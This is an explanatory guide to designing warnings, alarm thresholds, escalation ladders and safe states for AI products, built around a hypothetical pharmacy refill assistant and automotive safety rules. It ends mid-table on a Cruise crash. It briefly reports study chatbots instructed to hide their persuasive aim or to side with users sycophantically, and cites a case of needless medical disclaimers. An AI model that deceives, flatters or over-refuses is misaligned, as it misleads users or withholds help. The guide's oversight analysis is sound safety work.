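Suppose the pharmacy runs a separate check on each conversation. The check scores how likely an emergency is, and the developer chooses the score that sets off an alarm. The assistant still handles 200,000 conversations a month, of which 100 describe an emergency.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies that set off an alarm | 95% | 80% |
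| Ordinary conversations that set off an alarm | 1% | 0.05% |
| True alarms a month | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms a month | About 2,000 | About 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.5% | 44% |

With 199,900 ordinary conversations and only 100 emergencies, a 1 per cent false alarm rate produces 1,999 false alarms, while a 95 per cent detection rate produces 95 real ones. More than 95 per cent of the alarms are therefore false, even though the check may be very good at telling the two apart. A far larger share of the strict setting's alarms are real, but it misses 20 emergencies instead of 5. To catch the other 15, the pharmacy has to accept about 1,900 more false alarms, or about 127 for each extra emergency.

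Whether that is too many depends on who receives them. A patient who uses the assistant twice a month would get a false alarm about once in four years, far less often than a driver gets a nuisance alarm. If every alarm went to one team of pharmacists, the team would get about 70 a day, 3 of them real. NHTSA's limit per 100 miles works for cars because the driver who hears the alarm is also the person in danger. The pharmacy needs separate limits for patients and pharmacists.

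The time each alarm takes also matters. If a pharmacist needs three minutes to review a conversation, the 1,900 extra false alarms take 95 hours a month. If each alarm is instead a question that a patient answers in five seconds, the total is less than three hours, spread over 1,900 people.

### A two-stage design for the pharmacy

The developer can therefore use both settings. If a score falls between the sensitive and strict thresholds, the assistant asks a quiet yes-or-no question in the chat about new symptoms and holds the refill until the patient answers. If the patient answers "yes", or if the score is above the strict threshold, an interruption replaces the chat with advice to call for emergency help and alerts a pharmacist.

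Each month, 80 emergencies and 100 ordinary conversations would lead straight to an interruption. Another 15 emergencies and 1,900 ordinary conversations would lead to the question. If 12 of the 15 patients in an emergency answered "yes", and 5 per cent of the others did so because of a minor complaint, the design would interrupt 92 emergencies and 195 ordinary conversations. It would catch nearly as many emergencies as the sensitive setting alone, with about a tenth of the false interruptions. About a third of all interruptions would be for emergencies.

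The result depends heavily on those answers. If only 5 of the 15 patients answered "yes", the question would add little to the strict setting, and the developer would need a better question or a lower threshold for interruptions. The assistant may recognise some of the remaining emergencies itself, so the developer should test the whole product against its limit of 1 missed emergency in 1,000.

A car moves from caution to alarm as its sensors detect that an obstacle is getting closer. A patient's message does not change while the assistant waits, so the assistant can move from caution to alarm only on the basis of the patient's answer.

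But the reasons for using one stage in a car still apply. A patient who writes "I can't breathe" should get the interruption at once, because asking a question first would waste time. The finding about signals that use the same sense also suggests that the interruption should be distinct from the chat messages, for example by filling the screen or making a sound, so that a patient who has just dismissed a question does not dismiss the interruption in the same way.

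### Setting a threshold on an estimate

A car measures distance and speed, so its designers can use the stopping formula to calculate a first warning distance before any testing. A score of 0.8 from the pharmacy's check has no such physical meaning. To find out how many emergencies score above 0.8, the developer has to run the check on conversations people have already labeled.

The difference is one of degree, because a car also has to predict what other drivers will do. Jones points out that this would cause some unnecessary warnings even if the measurements were perfect. Software that learns to predict danger has the same weakness. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested monitors that estimate whether a self-driving system's planned path will lead to a collision. With one false alarm every two minutes, the best monitor caught 34 to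 54 per cent of the dangerous episodes, depending on the driving system. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71 to 84 per cent.

Danger was also very common in that test, where the planned paths led to a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds. If such episodes were a hundred times rarer and the monitor gave one false alarm every two minutes, fewer than 3 in 100 alarms would be real. A developer whose test data contains many emergencies has to recalculate the share of alarms that would be real in ordinary use.

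An update to the model behind the check can shift the check's scores, so the developer should reset both thresholds when repeating the tests for each update. The check handles more than 6,000 ordinary conversations a day, so pharmacists would notice a jump in false alarms within a day, but a rise in missed emergencies could go unnoticed for months.

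## Design warnings for people who use AI products

A well-timed warning still fails if the reader carries on as before. The pharmacy's developer therefore has to decide what the patient will see, and can learn from five kinds of warning that AI products already give.

A car's dashboard is a good standard for judging the warnings in AI products. An oil pressure lamp comes on when the pressure drops, so the driver learns something about the engine at that moment. Drivers would learn nothing from a lamp that was always lit. Colours help because drivers know that red means danger and amber means caution, whichever car they are in. Most AI warnings lack at least one of these properties.

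| Warning | Example | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | "ChatGPT can make mistakes" on the chat page | Nothing, because it is always there |
| Disclaimer in an answer | A statement that the model is not a doctor | Usually the model's own choice of words, or a fixed text added to every answer |
| Confidence display | Doubtful words shaded red | A score, only loosely connected to whether the answer is wrong |
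| Machine or break reminder | "This chatbot is AI, not human" | Nothing, or a timer |
| Crisis message | A helpline number | Signs of a crisis in what the user wrote |

A good warning makes people less likely to follow wrong answers without making them reject right ones. An experiment on warnings has to measure both effects, but many measure only one or neither.

### Standing notices

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's own notice on 186 medical students. Each student read three cases, each with signs of two diagnoses, chose one diagnosis, then read an argument for the other that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with the notice and 15.3 per cent without it.

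The trial was too small to rule out that the notice halved the odds of a change, or more than doubled them. The students also ignored most of the advice, so there was little reliance for the notice to reduce. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the trial can't show whether the notice helps people reject wrong answers specifically.

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had 603 Americans read either a deliberately misleading, one-sided, AI-generated case for trickle-down economics or an unrelated article. One group saw ChatGPT's notice after the misleading article. The notice had no significant effect on their trust in AI or on the article's influence on their reasoning. Another group first read a longer explanation of why AI makes errors, which lowered their trust in AI generally, but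 the article still influenced them. In a second experiment, correcting the misleading content reduced its influence. A pharmacy that discovers it has given patients a wrong dose should therefore send them the right one, since a general caution may have no effect.

The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers.

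A standing notice can still be useful because it takes up little space and helps new users know what to expect. One of Microsoft's design guidelines is to help people understand how often an AI system may make mistakes. ChatGPT's notice doesn't include an error rate, but the pharmacy could write, "In our tests, about 1 in 700 answers about doses was wrong" (an illustrative figure).

Companies may also want a notice as legal protection, though Blanchard and colleagues think this protection is limited. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

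### Disclaimers attached to answers

Disclaimers inside answers could be more informative than a standing notice if models added them only where they were needed, but models have largely stopped adding them to medical answers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou asked models from several companies 500 common medical questions, three times each. They counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one, so advice to see a doctor did not count.

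| Year of the model's release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Disclaimers were less common where an error would be most dangerous. Across all years, they appeared in 4.8 per cent of answers about emergencies and 2.5 per cent of those about drug safety and interactions, compared with 14.1 per cent of those about symptoms and treatment. The pharmacy's developer can't rely on a model to add disclaimers unprompted.

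*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. Disclaimers appeared in 11 per cent of the answers, though 21 of the models included them in less than 2 per cent of their answers. The overall figure is higher than the earlier audit's, but the newer audit used different questions and a different counting method, so the increase does not mean that disclaimers are becoming more common again.

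In the same audit, 85 per cent of answers recommended seeing a professional. Treatment was a reasonable option for the conditions described in 17 of the 19 cases, so the high rate alone does not show that the advice is as uninformative as a warning lamp that is always lit. The other two cases described ordinary stress and grief three weeks after the death of a spouse. A developer could test whether a model's advice is informative by checking how much less often it appears in cases like those two.

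Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. But unnecessary caution can do harm. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), a position paper, describes a worried user whose doctors had probably ruled out anything life-threatening. Google's Gemini replied that it was not a medical professional and that the user should see one if worried, which could have made the anxiety worse.

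The best evidence for disclaimers comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the full context.

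On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed wrong advice 44 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those who did not. They followed right advice slightly more often, at 71 per cent compared with 66. Designers want both effects, but the evidence is modest. It comes from two questions, the disclaimer did not clearly help with the jars, and final accuracy did not differ significantly. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see on every answer.

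### Confidence displays

Software can shade the words to which a language model gave a low probability. Unlike a standing notice, the shading depends on a measurement. But it may mark a correct word because the model split the probability between "pill" and "tablet", or miss a wrong dose because the model gave it a high probability.

Bo and colleagues tested red shading as well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) also tested it in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either a single bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or words shaded red.

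| Experiment | Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | None | 66% | 56% |
| | Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| | Words shaded red | 52% | 38% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, medical questions | None | 83% | 52% |
| | Bar for the whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| | Diagram of the argument | 82% | 52% |
| | Words shaded red | 89% | 57% |

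The percentages are comparable only within each experiment, because Bo and colleagues counted only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

Red shading had opposite effects in the two experiments. On the logic questions, it made people follow wrong advice less often, and probably correct advice too, although the drop for correct advice was not statistically significant. On the medical questions, it increased overall agreement with the model from 67 to 73 per cent. Red has no settled meaning in a chatbot's answer, and readers may have taken the unshaded words as confirmed.

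None of the displays significantly improved accuracy on the medical questions. The diagram also made people less likely to check for themselves. With it, they clicked on a source link for 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent without a display.

In both experiments, about half the answers were wrong, but a real product should be wrong far less often. Suppose the pharmacy assistant gives 10,000 dose answers, 14 of them wrong, and patients respond to red shading as people did on the logic questions. They would follow 2.5 fewer wrong answers but reject about 1,400 more right ones. Some of those patients would phone a pharmacist, and others might skip a dose. Even if the shading made patients only one percentage point less likely to follow right answers, they would reject about 100 more of them.

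The developer should therefore reserve warnings for answers that a check has flagged. If a patient asks about a brand name that is missing from the drug database, the assistant could reply, "I can't find this name. Ask the pharmacist before you take it." Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which telling people where an AI system tends to fail helped them detect its errors in three kinds of task. They consider such targeted cues promising but say the evidence is still limited.

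Showing the source of an answer may also work better than a confidence score. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, while explanations made them rely more on both. The pharmacy assistant could show the relevant line of the prescription next to each dose. A patient who reads "10 milligrams a day" beside a prescription for 10 milligrams a week might notice the error.

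### Reminders that the user is talking to a machine

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of disclosure just before it became compulsory. They had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for a government policy, and measured their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the chat.

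Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The label added little information, since at least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide that it was trying to persuade people. The experiment did not compare true claims with false ones, so this group may have discounted good arguments as well as bad ones.

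In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that was instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A stronger banner, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, but they remained about as convinced that they were right and no more willing to repair the relationship. A developer who tested this banner only by asking people how much they trusted the chatbot would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

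California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, also requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI. According to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025), this requirement applies when a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, but the law does not explain how to apply that test. Operators must always make this disclosure to users they know are minors. At least every three hours of continuing use, they must also remind these users to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An earlier version of the bill, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, required the not-human reminder for all users. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

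The pharmacy assistant would probably fall outside this law because patients do not use it for companionship, but the three-hour reminder is still instructive. Like a service light that comes on after a set distance, it has a measurable trigger, but elapsed time is only a rough guide to whether anything is wrong. A teenager could spend three hours on a harmless story or become distressed in ten minutes.

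Public health and media researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo think compulsory reminders that users are talking to a chatbot could do harm. In an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that people who deliberately seek out a chatbot already know what it is, and that a reminder could deepen an isolated person's distress. They expect less risk in less emotional conversations, and call for research on the best wording and timing.

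The first point fits the results of both banner experiments. The second is a plausible concern, but neither experiment tested it, since both used short chats and labels that stayed on the screen. Neither shows how a reminder affects a lonely teenager after three hours of chatting. Future trials should also test the two halves of California's reminder separately, because an app can suggest a break without repeating that the chatbot is a machine.

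### Crisis messages

A crisis message is the closest of the five to a dashboard lamp, because it should appear only when the user's words suggest danger. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm. Under the text in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, the protocol must include a message referring them to a crisis service such as a hotline, and the operator must publish the protocol's details online. Operators must also tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they made, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

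That number will be hard to interpret. A low count could mean few users were in crisis or that the software missed most of them, and a high count could include many false alarms. The count also doesn't show whether anyone contacted the helpline. To judge the message, the state would need to know how many crises the software missed and what people did after reading the message.

Detection is a weakness. In October 2026, the non-profit group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites this finding to argue for mandatory safety tests, which no federal law specifically requires of chatbot companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for such laws, and the passage it quotes gives no failure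 rate.

The pharmacy's emergency interruption has the same purpose as a crisis message, so its developer should measure whether patients call for help. A message that ends with "contact a healthcare provider if you are concerned" leaves the decision to a patient who may not realise how serious the symptoms are. The message "Chest tightness can be a heart attack. Call emergency services now" gives both the reason and the action.

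### How to write and test a warning

1. **Choose the action.** Write down what the patient might wrongly do and what they should do instead. "Be careful" is not an action, but "ask the pharmacist before taking the next tablet" is.
2. **Find a trigger.** Link the warning to something software can measure, such as a dose that differs from the prescription. If no trigger exists, publish the text as a standing notice and do not count it as a safeguard in the hazard analysis.
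3. **Write the message.** State the problem and the action in words a worried patient can follow. Use each colour for one level of urgency throughout the product, and explain it in words too.
4. **Test it with right and wrong answers.** Give volunteers invented prescriptions, so that nobody takes a wrong dose, and show the warning to a random half. Record what they do as well as what they think of the assistant. Detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent in the share who follow a wrong answer takes about 390 people in each group, for an 80 per cent chance of success. If 90 per cent normally follow a right answer, showing that the warning lowers this by less than 3 percentage points takes about 1,240 in each group.
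5. **Recalculate for real use.** Combine the results with the product's actual error rate and the number of times the warning will appear, including false alarms. Compare the wrong answers it stops with the right ones it makes people reject.
6. **Test it again after some weeks.** Use people who have seen the warning many times, because a message that works on first reading may not work on the twentieth.

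## Escalate when the person in charge does not respond

Even a clear warning does not help if nobody responds to it. A driver may be distracted, and a patient may miss an alert after putting their phone down. Car makers plan for this with an *escalation ladder*, a series of increasingly strong warnings, each with a time limit. If the driver does not respond to any of them, the car acts by itself. These ladders matter most when someone supervises a system that is usually right, because supervisors of such systems tend to stop watching.

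### Why supervisors stop watching

At Level 2 of driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching but must be ready to take over when the car gives notice. *Human Factors Design Guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving* (Campbell, Brown et al., 2018) describes an old principle for dividing work between people and machines, which is to automate as much as possible and leave the rest to the person, but to automate a function only if it will never suddenly need human help. Level 2 fails that condition because the driver's main remaining job is to notice rare errors and correct them at once.

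Several studies suggest that drivers do this job badly. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) summarises them for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group. In one, drivers with experience of assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted when the assistance was on as when they drove manually. In another, the longer people used the system, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. An older study found that looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

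By contrast, NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* found no link between drivers doing other things at the wheel and whether the assistance was on. Its 120 drivers each borrowed a car for four weeks, and together they drove 70,384 miles with both steering and speed assistance active. The results may differ because four weeks is too short for bad habits to form. If so, a short trial of an AI product would also make its supervisors look more careful than they will be a year later.

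Better systems can make the problem worse. The introduction to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) warns that the better a system is, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it. Suppose that the pharmacy assistant proposes 4 wrong refills in 1,000 and a pharmacist catches 90 per cent of them, so 0.4 in 1,000 reach patients. An improved model proposes only 2, but if the pharmacist now catches 60 per cent, 0.8 get through. (All figures for the pharmacy in this section are illustrative.)

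### The ladder when the car is driving

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways at up to 130 kilometres an hour. The car has to return control to the driver when it approaches its exit, for example, or meets roadworks or bad weather. The text in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out these steps:

1. The car issues a *transition demand*, a request to take over, and stops any entertainment on its own screens.
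2. Within 4 seconds, it makes the request stronger.
3. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins to bring itself to a stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the first request. It can begin at once after a severe failure.

The car keeps driving while it waits. A supplement adopted in 2025, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), mainly concerns lane changes.

Before it needs a response, the car also has to check that the driver can give one. It looks for at least two signs of availability in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of a control. If it finds fewer than two, it gives a distinct warning and, within 15 seconds, a transition demand. It also issues a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. The pharmacy could likewise check that a pharmacist is on duty and answering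 before the assistant accepts requests that need one.

### The ladder when the driver is supervising

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems and applies in the EU, Japan and elsewhere, but not in the United States. The current version, the 01 series of amendments, became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2025). It has separate escalation steps for drivers who take their hands off the wheel and drivers who take their eyes off the road. The table gives the latest permitted time for each step, in seconds after the driver lets go or looks away, derived from the text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025). The first row shows the older rules that Mütze describes.

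| Situation | First request | Stronger request | Order to take control | Final response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older rules, hands off the wheel | 15 | 30 | None | 60 (assistance switches off) |
| Regulation 171, hands off the wheel | 5, or 10 if the driver is watching the road | 15 or 20 | Not required | 25 or 30 |
| Regulation 171, eyes off the road | 5 | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Regulation 171, hands-free at 130 km/h, eyes off the road | 3.5 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 16.5 |

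Under the older rules, a car could travel two kilometres at motorway speed with nobody holding the wheel, then switch off its driving assistance even though the driver had already ignored two warnings. In some cars, a weight on the steering wheel prevented the warnings. Under Regulation 171, the final response is to stop the car.

A hands-on request can begin as a dashboard symbol, but the stronger request that follows must add sound or vibration. In NHTSA's test-track experiments, the most effective requests to take over also included a nonvisual signal.

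Regulation 157 sets a *minimum* of 10 seconds before the car normally begins to stop, because the car can drive safely while the driver gets ready. Regulation 171 instead sets *maximum* times, because the driver is supposed to be the safeguard and nobody is watching the road until the driver looks up. Anyone designing an escalation ladder therefore has to know whether waiting is safe. For example, a prescription refill on hold can usually wait for hours, while a patient with chest pain needs a much faster response.

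Regulation 171 also penalises repeated inattention. The original version required a lockout for the rest of the drive, but only after more than one final response. Now the system must stay off for at least 30 minutes after a single final response, two orders to take control because of inattention, or three stronger requests within half an hour. Manufacturers may set lower limits.

Mütze criticised the five-second limit for eyes off the road while the first version was still a draft, because five seconds is two and a half times as long as the two-second glance that doubles the risk. The 3.5-second limit for hands-free driving only partly addresses this objection. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car still travels 126 metres in 3.5 seconds.

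Meanwhile, in January 2026, delegates endorsed new rules that let driver assistance systems overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-free on motorways and hands-on elsewhere. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) objects that drivers will pay less attention as the car does more. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative had similar reservations and thought the changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that a UN committee adopted a 02 series of amendments that June.

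### How Ford's ladder failed

In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda on a highway in San Antonio at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stopped car in Philadelphia at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and two people died. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact. The cars' collision avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at that speed at night, which left the driver as the only safeguard.

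NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in how Ford monitored drivers. One was that a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction warning. If the timer allowed five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.5 seconds and back for 0.3 would spend 94 per cent of the time looking away and never get a warning. The San Antonio driver, distracted by the car's central screen, glanced at the road repeatedly but too briefly to notice the Honda.

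The Philadelphia driver was probably using a phone. Ford's monitor could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight, so a driver could hold up a phone there without setting off a warning. This crash is weaker evidence against the ladder than the San Antonio crash because the Philadelphia driver was also speeding and impaired by alcohol. The San Antonio driver was sober and had enough time to avoid the Honda.

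The NTSB recommended that Ford add up short distractions over a longer period and distinguish real glances at the road from glances at a phone. Regulation 171 already partly addresses repeated short distractions. If a driver looks back at the road after an eyes-on request, then looks away for one second within the next two seconds, the system must immediately issue another request. Manufacturers must also have a way to handle repeated short glances away from the road in general. A phone held in front of the windscreen remains harder to detect under these rules, which rely mainly on the direction of the driver's gaze to assess attention.

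### What software knows about its supervisor

A car can continuously measure a driver's gaze and grip, but neither proves that the driver is thinking about the road. The original text of Regulation 171 says that monitoring cannot directly assess mental disengagement. An AI product usually has much less information about its user. When a pharmacist clicks "approve", the developer cannot tell from the click whether the pharmacist read the prescription. Silence is also ambiguous, because a patient who does not answer may have closed the app, called an ambulance or collapsed.

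Regulation 171 requires car makers to prevent drivers from satisfying a hands-on request with a quick tap on the wheel. A one-click approval is much like that tap, so the pharmacy's developer could instead ask the pharmacist to select the patient's current dose from the record before approving a refill. This takes more attention, although people can learn to do it mechanically too.

A better check is to plant errors. Each day, the software could add one fake refill containing an error to the pharmacist's queue, record the pharmacist's decision, and cancel the refill either way. By the rule of three, a pharmacist who rejects 30 in a row probably misses fewer than 10 per cent of errors like these. Car makers can't safely do the same with false obstacles on a public road. But the pharmacy test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and pharmacists may be more careful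 if they know about it.

### Approval requests from AI agents

Developers who use coding agents face the same choice as drivers. Doshi and colleagues note that some review every change and approve every use of a tool, while many let the agent act with little oversight and accept risks such as accidentally deleted files. Asking for approval more often does not necessarily make the work safer, because people start to approve requests out of habit.

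Doshi et al. suggest that their calendar agent ask before emailing outsiders but not before emailing the user's colleagues, as one way to limit its requests to consequential actions. This would be unsafe without a separate rule to block private data, since the user's colleagues were the ones who learned of the medical appointment. Developers should use the hazard analysis to decide which actions are consequential, because it already lists each action's possible losses.

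In the pharmacy example, suppose the assistant proposes 2,000 refills a day and 4 are wrong. A pharmacist who checked every request for 30 seconds would need almost 17 hours a day and would find one error in every 500 requests. Now suppose software selects 60 a day for review, such as refills where the dose has recently changed, and these include 3 of the 4 errors. At three minutes each, the reviews take three hours, and 1 request in 20 is wrong, which gives the pharmacist a reason to keep looking.

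The selective design lets one wrong refill a day through without a human check. If the pharmacist catches 90 per cent of the errors in the shorter queue, the design stops 2.7 errors a day. Requiring the pharmacist to approve every refill would be safer only if the pharmacist caught more than 67.5 per cent of the errors in the longer queue. The developer can measure both rates with planted errors before choosing a design.

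### Alerts to other people

A car has only one driver to warn, but a chatbot company can alert someone other than the user, such as a parent, a contact the user has named or a human reviewer. An alert may reveal something the user has told nobody else, so a false alarm can do harm even if the recipient does nothing.

A parent can often help at once. But if a teenager has written about violence at home, an alert to the violent parent could put the teenager in more danger. Teenagers who expect alerts may also stop mentioning their problems. Letting the user choose the contact avoids some of these problems, but the choice can become outdated, for example if the contact is now a former partner whom the user may not want to involve. Human reviewers can dismiss false alarms before a family hears about them, but they are strangers reading a private conversation. They also see so many false alarms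 that they may become inattentive themselves.

Contacting the patient before alerting a relative can prevent many false alerts. The pharmacy's two-stage warning interrupts 287 conversations a month, of which 92 are emergencies. If every interruption also alerted a relative, 195 of the alerts would be false. A pharmacist could instead phone the patients who do not respond to the interruption and alert a relative only if the patient does not pick up. If 30 per cent do not respond and half of those do not answer the phone, relatives would get about 43 alerts a month, 29 of them false. The drawback is that relatives would be alerted some minutes later for the 14 patients in an emergency who neither respond nor pick up.

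A relative who receives the alert "Please call Maria now" learns much less than one who receives a copy of Maria's message, but still knows enough to check on her. When patients open an account, the pharmacy should let them choose a contact, or none, and show them the exact wording of the alert.

### A ladder for the refill assistant

The pharmacy needs two escalation procedures because the assistant depends on patients to answer questions about symptoms and on pharmacists to review the refills that software has selected.

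| Rung | Patient has not answered a question about symptoms | Pharmacist has not reviewed a refill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question in the chat, with the refill on hold: 2 minutes | Request in the pharmacist's queue: 4 hours |
| 2 | Full-screen message with a sound and advice on when to call emergency services: 2 minutes | Alarm on the pharmacist's screen: 30 minutes |
| 3 | A pharmacist phones the patient: within 5 minutes | A second pharmacist receives the request: 1 hour |
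| 4 | A second pharmacist phones if the first has not: within 3 minutes | The duty manager assigns someone: 30 minutes |
| 5 | If the patient does not pick up, the named contact receives an alert: at once | The product moves to its safe state and a pharmacist tells the patient: at once |

The first escalation ladder reaches the named contact about 12 minutes after the question, and the second takes six hours. Waiting is safe on the second only until the patient runs out of tablets, so the time limits should be shorter for a patient with one day's supply left. On both ladders, the lack of a reply should never count as approval.

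The assistant should be able to skip rungs, as a car can under Regulation 171, so that its response to an obvious emergency starts at rung 2, with a pharmacist already alerted.

The developer can set the two-minute limits by measuring how long patients normally take to answer. If the limits are too short, pharmacists will phone people who are still typing. Under the two-stage design, about 1,900 patients a month get questions about symptoms. If a fifth do not answer in time and half of those respond to the full-screen message, pharmacists will make about 190 calls a month, or six a day. If patients having an emergency are as likely as others not to answer, only one or two of those 190 calls would reach an emergency. The share could be higher, because someone who has collapsed can't answer. After a few months, the pharmacy would have enough records of these calls to see whether rung 3 is worth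 the work.

The 30-minute lockout needs more care in a pharmacy, because a patient who loses the assistant must still be able to get medicine, just as a driver who loses BlueCruise can still drive. If a patient repeatedly dismisses the questions about symptoms, the assistant could stop handling that patient's refills and pass them to a pharmacist. If a pharmacist approves several planted errors, the requests should go to a colleague until someone finds out why. The queue may be too long for anyone to review properly.

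## Choose a safe state and a way to reach it

The last step of an escalation ladder is a safe state, which the developer has to choose well in advance. A bad choice can add to the harm. After a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi moved when it should have stayed still. Waymo's cars had the opposite problem, staying stopped when they should have moved, during a power cut in the same city in December 2025.

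### Four designs

A *fail-safe* design switches off the failed function. A fail-safe lane-keeping system, for example, switches off if dirt blocks its camera, and the driver steers. This design suits functions the car can do without, so it would be a poor choice for brakes.

A *fail-operational* design has a backup that keeps the system working after a failure. Self-driving cars need this for steering and braking because a driver who has stopped watching the road may take ten seconds to respond. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* says that this limited fallback places high safety demands on every component that detects or reacts to danger.

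The backup is usually weaker than the full system. BMW's example car brakes when two of its three sensors detect an obstacle. If each sensor independently misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, the car fails to brake for about 3 obstacles in a million when all three sensors work. If one sensor breaks, the other two must both detect the obstacle, and the car fails to brake for about 2,000 in a million. Braking when either remaining sensor detects an obstacle would cut this to 1 in a million, but a single false detection could then stop the car. Either way, the backup is good enough for ending the journey safely, but not for weeks of driving.

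In *reduced operation*, the system keeps working at a lower level of performance. A car with a faulty accelerator sensor may enter *limp-home mode*, which limits engine power but still lets the driver reach a garage. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train that loses its lidar and continues on cameras alone, moving more slowly and keeping more distance from possible obstacles.

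A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so its last resort is a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible. A stop in the wrong place can cause a crash. IEEE Spectrum describes a Cruise robotaxi that braked hard halfway through a left turn in June 2022 because its software wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The oncoming car hit it, and passengers in both cars were hurt.

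### The time budget

A safe state helps only if the car reaches it before the fault does harm:

time to detect + time to react < time the fault needs to cause harm

ISO 26262 calls the right-hand side the *fault-tolerant time interval*. Suppose a steering fault accelerates a car sideways at 2 m/s² when the car is 0.8 metres from the next lane. The car crosses the line after √(2 × 0.8 / 2), or about 0.9 seconds, before a driver who needs 1.5 seconds can react.

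Now suppose software detects the fault in 0.05 seconds and cuts the steering motor 0.1 seconds later. By then the car has moved only 2 centimetres sideways, though it is still drifting at 0.3 metres per second. The driver has about 2.6 seconds to correct the drift, which is enough. An automatic reaction can solve just part of the problem if it leaves a person enough time to handle the rest.

### The Cruise car that moved

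On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. Koopman reconstructs what followed from the investigation reports:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car stops, with the pedestrian underneath |
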